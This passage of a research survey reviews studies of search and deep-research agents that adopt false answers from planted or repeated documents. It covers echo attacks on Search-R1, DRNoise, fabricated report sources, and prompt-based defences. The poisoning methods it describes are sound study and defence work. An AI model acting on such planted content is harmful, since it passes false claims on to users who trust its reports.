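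Korn's 38-point improvement from repeated search does not show that a trained agent would still be much safer than a pipeline after losing the few points that Yang and colleagues attribute to training. The improvement comes from a stronger model answering single-step questions, while the loss comes from a small model answering questions with several steps. There is no particular reason to expect a small model to gain 38 points from searching again. GPT-4.1-mini gained only about 6 points on misinformation when Dong and colleagues let it decide how often to search, and outcome reward could make a model more inclined to stop early.

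Yang and colleagues could run the missing experiment with little extra work, because they already have the corpus, the false passages, the untrained model and the trained agents. They would only need to add a version of the untrained model that searches once and then answers. Finding enough questions that all three systems can answer would be harder, because a single-retrieval pipeline would get few multi-step questions right even on a clean corpus. The experiment would also need some harder questions, analysed separately, because people have the most reason to use an agent for those.

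## Repeated false claims and early stopping in trained agents

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of agents trained with an outcome reward. For each of seven released agents, including Search-R1, they selected the questions it answered correctly from a clean copy of Wikipedia. They then added eight paraphrased copies of one unsupported false claim and left the true evidence in place. The agents switched to the false answer on 59% to 73% of these questions.

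Much of the damage seems to happen because the agents stop searching before they reach the true evidence. Yang and colleagues also argue that outcome training makes agents easier to mislead, but their results on this are mixed.

### Deference with one, three and eight echoes

The test uses 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another dataset whose questions need facts from several articles. For each question, a language model wrote a short passage that states a plausible wrong answer without supporting it, then paraphrased that passage. Qwen3-32B wrote the passages for 507 questions and Phi-4 for the other 607, so the results don't depend on one model's style. The agents had Search-R1's usual limits of three passages per search and four searches per question.

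The paper contains two evaluations with slightly different figures. An initial audit compares Search-R1 with Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that had no search training. Search-R1's conditional deference in this audit was 48% with one echo and 66% with eight. In the main comparison, which covers all seven released agents, Search-R1's figures were 46.0% and 69.1%.

The table gives the main comparison. ZeroSearch learned to search without a real search engine, AutoRefine learned to refine what it retrieves as it reasons, and AWA-RL's training reward also accounts for abstention. The last column, evidence reach, covers all 1,114 questions, including those the agent got wrong on the clean corpus.

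| Agent | Deference, 1 echo | Deference, 3 echoes | Deference, 8 echoes | Evidence reach, 8 echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 46.0% | 63.3% | 69.1% | 13.3% |
| ZeroSearch | 53.0% | 69.6% | 72.9% | 7.3% |
| AutoRefine (Instruct) | 47.8% | 63.0% | 72.2% | 13.0% |
| AutoRefine (Base) | 40.5% | 57.2% | 59.8% | 18.1% |
| ReSearch | 43.5% | 64.5% | 68.9% | 20.9% |
| R1-Searcher | 33.3% | 54.2% | 61.9% | 21.0% |
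| AWA-RL | 48.4% | 55.6% | 58.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no search training | 41.9% | 57.2% | 58.8% | 7.1% |

A single false page overturned between a third and a half of the correct answers. That is far more than the 14.9% Korn found for a GPT-5-mini agent, but the model and the questions differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training. A larger model of the same family did no better. In the audit, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 deferred on 63% of its correct answers under eight echoes, and the 7-billion-parameter version on 61%.

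### Why the agents stop

When asked what year William Flannery's employer entered the publishing business, Search-R1 searched for "William Flannery architect for". All three results were echoes that named William Randolph Hearst as the employer and gave the year as 1890. Search-R1 answered 1890 and never looked up Hearst, whose article gives 1887.

The echo puts both steps of the question into one passage, so it closely matches a query about Flannery. The article on Hearst is unlikely to mention Flannery, and an agent will probably find it only by searching for Hearst. But the echo has already supplied an answer, so the agent has no obvious need for that second search.

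The search counts fit this account. In the audit, Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the clean corpus and about 1.9 with eight false echoes. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with true echoes, which state the correct answer in otherwise the same words, and Search-R1 again averaged about 1.9. Accuracy depended on whether the echoes were true. Search-R1 and the three Qwen2.5 models scored 17% to 26% on the clean corpus, 48% to 57% with eight true echoes and 5% to 9% with eight false ones. The agents stop because a passage states an answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

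Stopping at an echo can improve accuracy. Search-R1 answered about 26% of the questions correctly on the clean corpus, about 56% with eight echoes of a true claim and about 7% with eight echoes of a false one. If every question came with eight echoes, Search-R1 would be more accurate than on the clean corpus if more than about 40% of the echoed claims were true. In a collection where most repeated claims are true, an outcome reward would therefore favour stopping at the echo.

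Crowding also contributes to deference. Three echoes can fill a list of three results, which may be why going from one echo to three usually raised deference more than going from three to eight. But when Yang and colleagues gave Search-R1 five passages per search, too many for three echoes to fill, it still deferred on 62.6% of its correct answers, almost exactly as before. For the base version of AutoRefine, the longer list lowered deference under three echoes from 57.2% to 51.1%.

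Raising the search limit from four to eight made little difference. Search-R1 still made only about two searches under eight echoes and deferred 66.2% of the time. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini also gained nothing from a higher limit until they forced it to use every search allowed.

Yang and colleagues also made Search-R1 search longer, using software that rejected any answer it gave before its third search. The software also hid passages the agent had already seen, so the fair comparison is with runs that hid passages in the same way but let the agent stop at any point.

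| Search-R1, seen passages hidden | Deference, 1 echo | Deference, 3 echoes | Deference, 8 echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides when to stop | 40.3% | 59.6% | 64.4% |
| At least three searches | 20.2% | 36.0% | 55.5% |

This comparison is the best evidence that early stopping is a cause of the failure and not just a symptom, because the agent and the questions are the same in both rows. Forcing the agent to keep searching halved deference when there was one echo, but reduced it by only nine points when there were eight. Part of the reason may be that three searches return nine passages, and eight of those can be echoes.

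Extra searches must also look for the right evidence. One question asks who wrote the song sung by the performer of "The Story", and the echoes named Tim Hanseroth. On its own, Search-R1 made a second search, for "Tim Hanseroth". It read that he writes songs for the singer Brandi Carlile and gave his name. The correct answer is Phil Hanseroth, his bandmate and twin. The agent had looked into the false answer when it needed to look up the song. Searching more isn't enough by itself, since AWA-RL averaged three searches under eight echoes and still deferred on 58.6% of its correct answers.

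Prompted agents show a similar dependence on what they read first. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two models a fixed set of studies for each of 200 systematic-review questions and changed only the order of the search results. They scored each study from −1 to +1 by which side of the question it supported. The average score of the studies an agent opened changed by about 0.24 when the supporting studies were listed first instead of the opposing ones.

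### When the agent does find the true passage

If stopping early is the problem, an agent that reaches the primary evidence should do much better. Yang and colleagues checked this by taking the questions each agent could answer on the clean corpus and splitting them by whether the agent retrieved the primary evidence in the run with echoes. The analysis covers Qwen2.5-7B without search training, the same model trained with an exact-match reward, and a version whose reward subtracts points for wrong answers. It does not include Search-R1.

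| Agent | Echoes | Evidence reach | Deference, evidence retrieved | Deference, evidence missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search training | 1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% |
| No search training | 8 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| Exact-match reward | 1 | 72.0% | 27.0% | 56.8% |
| Exact-match reward | 8 | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 1 | 65.4% | 31.2% | 66.3% |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 8 | 22.1% | 24.5% | 84.5% |

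Evidence reach is higher here than in the earlier table because it is measured only on questions the agent could already answer. It fell by more than half for every agent as the number of echoes rose from one to eight. With eight echoes, the agents deferred on 70% to 85% of the questions where they missed the evidence and on 25% to 34% of those where they found it.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents weigh evidence well once they have it, and that their errors come from failing to find it. The drop in how often agents reach the evidence is good support for the second claim. The first is harder to establish, because the study did not randomly assign runs to find or miss the evidence. An agent may find the evidence more often when the question is easy or when it can partly recall the answer, and in both cases it would also be harder to mislead. It may also keep searching because it already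 treats the repeated claim as doubtful.

This selection probably gets stronger as echoes are added. The model without search training reached the evidence in about half of its runs with one echo, but in only a fifth with eight. The runs that still reached it may have involved the easiest questions, so extra echoes could make an agent more likely to defer on any given question even though the deferral rate among runs that reach the evidence stays flat. The sample is also small. The published percentages imply that, with eight echoes, this model retrieved the evidence on about 39 questions and deferred on 12 of them.

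The forced searches suggest that finding the evidence is only part of the solution. Making Search-R1 search at least three times under eight echoes raised the share of all questions for which it found the evidence from 14.0% to 29.5%, but its accuracy rose only from 7.3% to 11.0%. Some of the additional questions may have been too hard for it even with the evidence. But Yang and colleagues also report that agents in the forced runs still deferred to the majority of echoes after retrieving the evidence, which seems to conflict with their conclusion that agents overrule eight echoes as reliably as one.

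Deference of 25% to 34% is not low, given that the agent had the correct passage in front of it and had answered the same question correctly before. Other work suggests that models may fail to use good evidence even when they have it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tested whether models could judge a proposed answer and, separately, whether they would adopt it when it came from an outside source. On a set of logic problems, models that correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time.

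A cleaner experiment would insert the true passage into the search results of randomly chosen runs and compare them with the rest. Xiao and colleagues used a similar design with prompted agents. Across 4,800 runs, they varied whether the agent or a random draw chose the documents, and whether the agent could stop at any point or had to complete a fixed number of rounds. Applying this design to Search-R1 would separate the effect of missing the evidence from the effects of other differences between runs that miss it and runs that find it.

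### Does outcome training make deference worse?

Search-R1 deferred more often than Qwen2.5-7B, the model it started from, at every number of echoes. The gap was 4 to 5 points in the audit. In the main comparison, it was 4 points with one echo, 6 with three and 10 with eight.

The smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. The clean accuracy figures imply that Search-R1's rate is based on about 295 questions and its base model's on about 200. If the two sets were independent samples, the standard error of the difference between the rates would be about 4.5 points.

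The extra questions that Search-R1 can answer may also account for some of the gap. If it answers everything its base model does, plus about 95 more questions, and defers as often as the base model on the shared ones, it would have to defer on about three-quarters of the extra questions to produce the audit's gap under eight echoes. That is quite plausible. It would have to defer on about 90% of them to produce the 10-point gap in the main comparison, which is less plausible.

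In these comparisons, only the base model's prompt allowed it to abstain. A test in an appendix gave both models that prompt and hid passages they had already seen. Search-R1 then deferred on 42.8%, 59.8% and 66.0% of its correct answers with one, three and eight echoes, against 41.0%, 57.8% and 60.1% for the base model. The prompt therefore doesn't explain the gap, but under these matched conditions the gap is only about two points with one or three echoes and about six with eight.

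Yang and colleagues also trained three models themselves with an exact-match reward, using a prompt that allowed the models to abstain. This is a better test than comparing Search-R1 with its base model, because the instructions are the same before and after training and there is more than one starting model.

| Model | Training | Deference, 1 echo | Deference, 3 echoes | Deference, 8 echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
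| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 40.7% | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Exact match | 42.7% | 69.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 41.9% | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Exact match | 35.2% | 59.5% | 67.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 37.3% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Exact match | 33.8% | 61.3% | 66.7% |

Training raised deference at every number of echoes for the smallest model and lowered it at every number for Llama. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered deference by about 7 points with one echo and raised it by about 9 with eight. Each trained row here comes from a single training run. In the audit, two runs on Qwen2.5-7B ended at 63% and 69% with eight echoes, up from 61% before training, so the size of the increase is uncertain even for that model.

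Separating the cases where Qwen2.5-7B reached the primary evidence from those where it didn't suggests why the effect of training changes sign between one echo and eight. Exact-match training made the model reach the evidence more often, both with one echo (72% against 53%) and with eight (31% against 20%). But when the trained model missed the evidence under eight echoes, it deferred 82% of the time, against 70% for the untrained one. The trained model usually finds the evidence with one echo, so its better searching has the larger effect. With eight it usually doesn't, and its greater tendency to repeat the echo matters more.

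That readiness may come from the loss of abstention during training. Before training, both Qwen models often abstained when the researchers deleted the evidence for a question (36% of the time for the 3B model and 49% for the 7B), and training nearly eliminated this. Llama abstained only 5% of the time before training, so its abstention rate had little room to fall, and it was also the only model whose deference under eight echoes did not rise. This explanation fits all three models, but three are too few to confirm it.

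Outcome training also did not teach these agents to stop early. In a further test with a different search engine, Qwen2.5-7B without search training made 1.22 searches per question on the clean corpus and 1.10 with eight echoes. After exact-match training, it made 2.51 and 2.01. Training roughly doubled the number of searches, but the agent still stopped sooner when a passage stated an answer.

The problem may come more from training on clean data than from rewarding only the outcome. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GraphEcho*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to explore a network of fictional studies and decide whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was evenly mixed. In some training cases, five routes led to the same supporting study and one to an opposing study, so the correct verdict was "mixed". An agent that counted each route as a separate study would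 answer "support" and lose its reward.

One version of the training rewarded only the final verdict. Judging from the published differences, the agent trained this way was about 26 points more accurate than the untrained agent, with a share of available sources reached that was 11 points higher and a rate of repeat visits that was 6 points lower. Another version also penalised repeat visits and rewarded finding distinct sources. This cut repetition much further, but the agent stopped after about two steps. In cases with six sources, it reached about a third of them, compared with more than four-fifths for the untrained agent.

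Wang and colleagues point out that an agent which has read one study on each side can't tell from those two whether the evidence is balanced or four more supporting studies remain unread. A search agent that has read only a repeated claim is in a similar position, since nothing in the repetition reveals that a better source exists. Their results come from one training seed and from a network that labels each study's source, which web pages usually don't do. Still, the results show that an outcome reward can encourage wider searching when the training cases penalize relying on repetition.

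### Do models treat copies as separate sources?

Ideally, an agent would give eight copies no more weight than one. Let *L* be how many times likelier a page is to make a claim if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

odds after *m* independent pages = prior odds × *L*^*m*

odds after *m* copies of one page = prior odds × *L*

With even prior odds and a likelihood ratio of *L* = 3, one page makes the claim 75% likely. Eight independent pages would raise the odds to 6,561 to 1, but eight pages that only copy the same source would leave them at 3 to 1.

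Yang and colleagues' audit doesn't really establish their claim that trained search agents give echoes as much credence as independent sources. The agents do defer more as the number of echoes rises, but crowding and early stopping would produce the same rise in an agent that never counted sources. Among the runs that found the primary evidence, two of the three agents deferred less with eight echoes than with one. If the agents were counting sources, they should have deferred more, although the selection of easier questions could be hiding such an effect.

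According to Yang and colleagues, *Evidence Laundering* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that research agents without additional training treated paraphrased copies of a false claim as independent support. Other experiments fix what the model reads, which removes the effect of searching. These experiments don't test agents like Search-R1, but they show whether copying a claim is enough to persuade a model.

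In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about a fictional person or thing, one from a government agency and one from a social media user. The models generally preferred the government's version. Showing the social media table twice moved preferences towards it by 34 points on average when the copies had different usernames, and by 30 when they had the same username. Showing it once with both usernames in its heading moved preferences by only 6 points. Repeating the text therefore affected the models much more than adding a second user did.

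Results with news reports varied more. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four models one or more reports about invented people, then asked whether the claims in them were true. When the models saw three identical reports from different outlets rather than one, the share of false claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for Phi-4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after a single report.

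Adding copies did not always raise acceptance, which fell back to 44% for Llama and 50% for Phi-4 with ten copies. The outlets also mattered, unlike the usernames in Schuster and colleagues' test. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet.

Metales and colleagues also added a note explaining that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The note barely changed how Llama and Phi-4 responded, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting any of the claims. When the three reports were worded differently, as echoes are, Gemini still accepted 36% of the claims despite a note that the reports were rewrites of one story. So at least one capable model can discount copies when told about them, but a search agent seldom gets such a note.

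Some models discount repetition without being told to, if they can see where the evidence comes from. In a test without exploration, Wang and colleagues showed models one route to a supporting study, five routes to that same study, or five routes to five different studies. Qwen3-4B's stated confidence in the claim rose from 87.5% with one route to 95.0% with the repeated study, and only slightly more, to 95.4%, with five different studies. GPT-5-mini's confidence fell from 76.2% to 71.7% with the repeated study but rose to 79.6% with different ones. Kawada and Kellis, who tested 12 models, likewise found that successive pieces of evidence had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. That could reflect discounting, or simply that a nearly convinced model can't become much more confident.

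In many cases, though, most of the effect comes from the first unsupported report. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), agents wrongly marked false reports as verified in 45 of 60 cases when one publisher had issued three distinct reports, and in 47 when the reports came from several publishers that depended on one another. The rate was also 75% when one report was repeated. Search-R1 deferred on 46% of its correct answers after a single echo, so an agent that counted eight echoes as one would still have a serious problem.

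News outlets copy each other often enough for repeated claims to matter in practice. Metales and colleagues examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of them. Most were innocent copies, such as wire stories, syndicated material, and content shared between newspapers with the same owner. About 7% of the groups of copies spanned more than five outlets. The sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so the real groups are probably larger. Eight copies of a claim is therefore towards the high end for news, but plausible.

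An agent would also struggle to recognise many of the copies. The text-matching method behind the 18.9% figure caught 92% of lightly edited reprints. But when Metales and colleagues had three language models each rewrite the same 200 articles, it caught none of the 600 rewrites. A record of each page's declared sources would not be enough either. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that publishers can falsify such records, and that two documents with no declared source in common may still share one that neither declares.

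## False documents in the searches of larger research agents

Search-R1 and similar agents use small models, and a stronger model might read its sources more carefully. Researchers have tested this with commercial and large open models, some of them in deep research systems, which search many times and then write a long report. Developers mostly don't disclose how they trained these models, so the results can show whether greater general ability prevents the failure, but they can't isolate the effect of an outcome reward.

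### One false review among true records

*DRNoise*, from July 2026, gives the most detailed picture. In its 100 tasks, no true document states the answer outright, so the agent must work it out from records such as ledgers, rosters and audits by filtering them, ranking them or adding up costs. Each task has two separate sets of records, either of which is enough to reach the answer. In the noisy version of the corpus, the researchers add one ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer and change nothing else. The agent may search up to 100 times, and each search returns excerpts from five documents.

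In the supplier task described earlier, the records point to Brindle Components, but a short trade review names Orison Fabrication. One record, a directory, gives Brindle the code V-73 and Orison V-18. Others show when each safety certificate expires, which shipments belong to which supplier, and when each shipment was due and when it arrived. The agent has to join these records to check both the certificate and the three March deliveries. The second set of records also leads to Brindle, through payment accounts and gate logs.

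Rejecting Orison takes less work than identifying Brindle. One late shipment or a lapsed certificate is enough to reject Orison, but identifying Brindle requires checking its certificate and all three of its delivery times, and ruling out every other supplier.

The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy, clean corpus | Accuracy, noisy corpus | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
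| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Adding one document lowered the accuracy of the four stronger models by 66 to 88 points, and nearly all of the loss came from models switching to the planted answer. Skill on the clean corpus didn't predict resistance. MiMo and GPT-5.4 solved almost the same number of clean tasks, but MiMo deferred much more often. Qwen3-32B had the lowest deference rate, but it solved only about 13 clean tasks per run, so that rate is not good evidence of robustness.

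The failure also appeared in MiroFlow, a different research agent framework, where GPT-5.4's score fell from 70% to 22% in a single pair of runs.

In the baseline run for the follow-up tests, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks on the clean corpus and 12 on the noisy one. On every noisy task, it retrieved both the false document and at least one true record, so none of the failures happened because it found no true evidence at all. But it averaged 4.5 searches on the noisy corpus, down from 7.1, and retrieved a complete set of records on 16 tasks, down from 45. Evidence reach fell similarly when Yang and colleagues added echoes to the searches of small trained agents.

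GPT-5.4 solved 81 clean tasks but retrieved a complete set of records for only 45, so a complete set isn't necessary to solve a task. The agent may have combined records from both sets or guessed correctly from part of one. The drop in coverage is still large enough to suggest that the agent often stopped checking once it had read the review.

### Acquiring a refutation and using it

An agent may give the planted answer because it stopped before finding anything that contradicts it, or because it found a contradiction and gave the planted answer anyway. *DRNoise* separates the two with this formula:

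d = (1 − r)δ0 + rδ1

Here, d is the probability that the agent gives the planted answer after reading the false document, and r is the probability that it retrieves a refutation before it stops. The probability of giving the planted answer is δ0 without a refutation and δ1 with one.

In an invented example, an agent finds a refutation 40% of the time. It gives the planted answer 95% of the time when it finds no refutation and 50% of the time when it finds one (δ1). Its overall rate of giving the planted answer is then d = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Doubling the rate at which it finds refutations lowers d to 0.59, and cutting δ1 to 10% instead lowers d to 0.61. Either change alone leaves the agent giving the planted answer more than half the time, but making both lowers d to 0.27.

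The same framework shows why a generous search limit may not help. Suppose a refutation takes three steps to assemble. Before each search the agent has a 10% chance of stopping, and each search it runs has a 50% chance of completing a step. The chance that it completes a given step before stopping is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

and the chance that it completes all three is about 0.55, even with unlimited searches. A higher limit does nothing for an agent that has already stopped. That fits the earlier tests of Search-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini, in which raising the limit made little difference.

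*DRNoise* doesn't estimate r, δ0 or δ1, but it closely examines three GPT-5.4 failures chosen to show different situations. In one, the agent stopped after two searches that returned the same five documents, and nothing in them ruled out the planted answer. In another, it had to find a branch whose battery storage was online, but it chose one whose battery was listed as under maintenance.

The last case is another supplier task. By the seventh search, the agent had retrieved records showing that Palisade Coatings met every condition and that a shipment from Rook Machining, due at 11:30, arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned the record of the late shipment again, but the agent answered Rook Machining. It had solved the same task on the clean corpus in five searches, so stopping early can't explain this failure.

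Three selected cases can't show how common each problem is, but the published counts give some indication. GPT-5.4 retrieved a complete set of records on 16 noisy tasks and gave the planted answer on at least 10 of them. Sixteen tasks are few, and the count covers which documents the search returned, not whether the agent noticed the decisive lines. Even so, the result suggests that failing to use retrieved evidence is a substantial part of the problem.

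GPT-5.4 can usually reason correctly about the records when it doesn't have to search for them. When the researchers supplied all the original records directly, it solved all 100 tasks without the false document. With the false document added, it solved 91 and gave the planted answer on 8 of the other 9. So it solved at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it had switched to the planted answer when searching.

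The model can therefore reject most of these claims. The difficulty comes from the search, though perhaps not only from how much the agent retrieves. A model that receives every record at once doesn't have to decide whether to keep searching, or to connect a line from its second search with one from its seventh.

Some agents also retrieve a page with the correct answer but don't open it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (November 2026) gave agents a wrong hint rather than planting a document. An agent built on Qwen3.5 gave the hinted answer in ten runs. It had retrieved the page with the correct answer in eight of those runs but opened it in only three. An agent built on Nemotron gave the hinted answer in 21 runs and never retrieved the page in any of them. Because the two agents made this mistake for different reasons, the same remedy might not work for both.

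Which documents an agent opens can matter even when the added documents are true. *Lazy Grounding* (August 2026) added factual documents that answer a question close to the one asked. On one benchmark, Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one of them in 74 of 100 runs and lost 17.3 points of accuracy. The added documents appeared in Gemini 3 Flash's results just as often, but it opened one in only 2 runs and lost 3.3 points.

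### What makes GPT-5.4 check the records

To test how much the false review's influence depends on stating an answer outright, *DRNoise* replaces one set of records with a report that states the true answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the noisy corpus rose from 12% to 63%, and its conditional deference fell from 84.0% to 35.8%. Much of the original failure therefore arose because the false answer was stated outright while the true one had to be pieced together. But GPT-5.4 still adopted the false answer on more than a third of the tasks when the true one was just as easy to read.

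The apparent source mattered less. Deference barely changed, at 82.7%, when the claim appeared as an official audit report. It fell to 54.3% when the claim appeared as an anonymous forum post, which still displaced more than half of the answers that GPT-5.4 had previously worked out from records. The forum post was also worded more tentatively, so the source may not account for the whole drop.

The researchers also tried three additions to the agent's instructions:

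| Instruction | Accuracy, noisy corpus | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 12% | 84.0% |
| Verify the answer against the retrieved documents and keep searching | 28% | 69.1% |
| Do not rely on summaries that state an answer; check the records | 67% | 19.8% |
| Cite at least two records that support the answer | 64% | 21.0% |

The general instruction may have done little because an agent can follow it and still be wrong. The agent has to check whether the retrieved documents support its answer, and the false review does support Orison. The specific instructions worked much better, but they come close to identifying the planted document. On the supplier task, for instance, only the false document names a qualifying supplier outright. Many summaries on the open web are accurate, so an agent that distrusted all of them would do a lot of unnecessary work. The paper therefore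 treats these results as a test of whether GPT-5.4 can recover, not as a fair trial of a defence.

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) tested ten agents on shopping questions after adding pages that promote invented brands. They counted an agent as recovering if it first accepted the brand, then found independent evidence and left the brand out of its recommendation. A cautionary prompt made agents verify more often, but the extra verification rarely led to recovery. They also cite a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted fake reviews of it online, after which several chatbots recommended it.

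### False conclusions in long reports

*Is Deep Research Reliable?*, also from July 2026, tests agents that write long reports. For each of 100 research tasks, a system called MisKnow-Agent generates a false conclusion and documents that support it. One task asks how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The planted documents recommend an invented keyword in the chemistry program Gaussian 23 and cite an invented review that endorses it.

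The researchers ran two open frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three large open models. On average, a single planted document led the agents to endorse the false conclusion in 54.7% of reports. Adding more documents made little difference. The average was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five.

These falsehoods are difficult in a different way from those in *DRNoise*. The shipment record directly contradicts the claim about Orison, but few people would publish a page saying that a particular keyword doesn't exist. To reject the claim that it does, the agent would have to look in the official manual and treat the keyword's absence as evidence.

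Timing had the largest effect. Agents adopted the planted documents' conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search results, and in 85.5% when they first appeared in the last results before writing. WebThinker adopted it less often than DeerFlow when the documents came early (27.7% against 53.3%) but slightly more often when they came late (87.7% against 83.3%). WebThinker was no better at rejecting a claim it had just read, so its advantage with early documents probably came from later searches that displaced the false material.

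Documents written like research papers were the most persuasive, with an adoption rate of 61.0%, compared with 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Attributing the papers to less prestigious institutions lowered their rate to 46.2%. But a formal style doesn't always make false documents more persuasive. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 on fact-checking. The models reached wrong verdicts more often after reading false passages in a neutral newswire style (54.8%) than in a formal style full of citations (42.4%).

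The researchers also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. They couldn't alter its internal search, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources and left its web search on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three, but in only 8% when the three came from low-authority institutions. These rates aren't directly comparable with the others, because a system may give more weight to documents its user supplies than to search results.

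The three models in the main test relied in their reports on false documents that they had earlier identified as misleading. They belonged to a panel of five models that vetted the planted documents, each using a search tool. The researchers kept a document only if all five classified it as misleading, so the panel's perfect record on the final set is by design. Each model could therefore recognise these documents as false, but nothing prompted it to run the check during its research.

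Other experiments have also found that models can recognize unreliable material when that is their only task, but are still influenced by it during other tasks. When Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini only to filter search results, it caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages and roughly halved how often those pages misled agents. Reminding agents that some websites may be unreliable had little effect. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (October 2026) inserted an invented concept into material that models used to rank options. When asked directly, most of the models called the concept fake in 62% to 95% of trials, but it still influenced their rankings.

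Prompting for verification partly protected the report-writing agents. Without a defence, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports, depending on the model. An instruction to corroborate important claims lowered this to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report lowered it to 20–58%, and with both defences the range was 15–62%. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could retrieve the planted documents again and accept them.

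### One bad page, with very different results

Shah and Ozgur tested OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 by putting one false article at the top of the first search results. A tool call here is either a search or a request to read an article.

| Model | Accuracy, no false article | Accuracy, false article first | Tool calls, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 and 6.61 |
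| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 and 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 and 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 and 1.13 |

The agents hardly searched more, despite having almost no limit on tool calls, whereas GPT-5.4 searched less in *DRNoise*. GPT-4o averaged barely one call, so it must usually have answered from the titles and snippets of a single search. The models also stayed confident. For GPT-5, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from about 30 percentage points to 64.

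Shah and Ozgur always put the false article in the top position, so their experiment can't establish their suggestion that agents treat that position as a sign of reliability. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* varied the position within a list and found adoption rates of 66.2% at the front and 64.5% at the back. Those agents write long reports and may read every result, so position could matter more for an agent that opens one or two pages. The more cautious conclusion from Shah and Ozgur's experiment is that the false article did so much damage because every agent was certain to see it on its first search.

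Dong and colleagues report much lower rates for some of the same models. The table covers only their misinformation cases and shows how often the unreliable page misled the model. Most runs date from September 2025, but those for the two Claude models date from November 2025.

| Model | Single search | Agent with up to three searches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8% | 83.8% |
| o4-mini | 76.1% | 65.6% |
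| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.2% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.9% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.1% | 10.6% |

These are the most encouraging results for strong models. GPT-5-mini's 10.1% is close to Korn's 14.9% for the same model with a plain false passage. The section on false results and unreliable-looking sources covers results for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano with worse evidence.

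GPT-5 resisted a false page more than 90% of the time in Dong and colleagues' test but lost 47 points of accuracy in Shah and Ozgur's, perhaps partly because the truth was harder to find in the second. Even without the false article, GPT-5 answered only 65% of Shah and Ozgur's questions correctly, and 43% of the sites in their invented web have low credibility. Their false articles also contain made-up statistics and study names that contradict the true answer. Dong and colleagues didn't ask for persuasive pages, and they showed each false page beside five authentic results. When they selected cases that had misled GPT-5-mini instead of the small Qwen3-8B, the agents they tested did consistently worse.

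This explanation agrees with *DRNoise*, in which deference fell by more than half when a document stated the true answer. A strong model may therefore handle a crude false page well on an easy question but still fail when the true answer is hard to establish.

Unreliable pages appear in search results often enough to matter. In a sample of 8,933 top-ranked results for realistic queries, Dong and colleagues classed 4.3% as content farms or similar low-credibility sites. They also gave an agent built on Qwen3-8B a set of 1,000 health questions, chosen because they were obscure and had no settled answer. With search turned on, the agent switched its answer between yes and no on 46 of them, often towards accepting an unproven treatment.

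### More reasoning and newer models

If agents fail because they don't check, giving them more time to reason might help. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SealQA* without planting false documents. They wrote questions for which ordinary search results conflict or don't help. Their hardest set contains 111 questions that several models had failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts.

In June 2025, with thinking time set to low, medium and high, OpenAI's o3 answered 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% of the hardest questions correctly, and o4-mini answered 6.3%, 5.4% and 4.5%. Pham and colleagues added GPT-5 after the benchmark's release. It reached 43.2% at its best setting, though it may have been able to find the published questions online.

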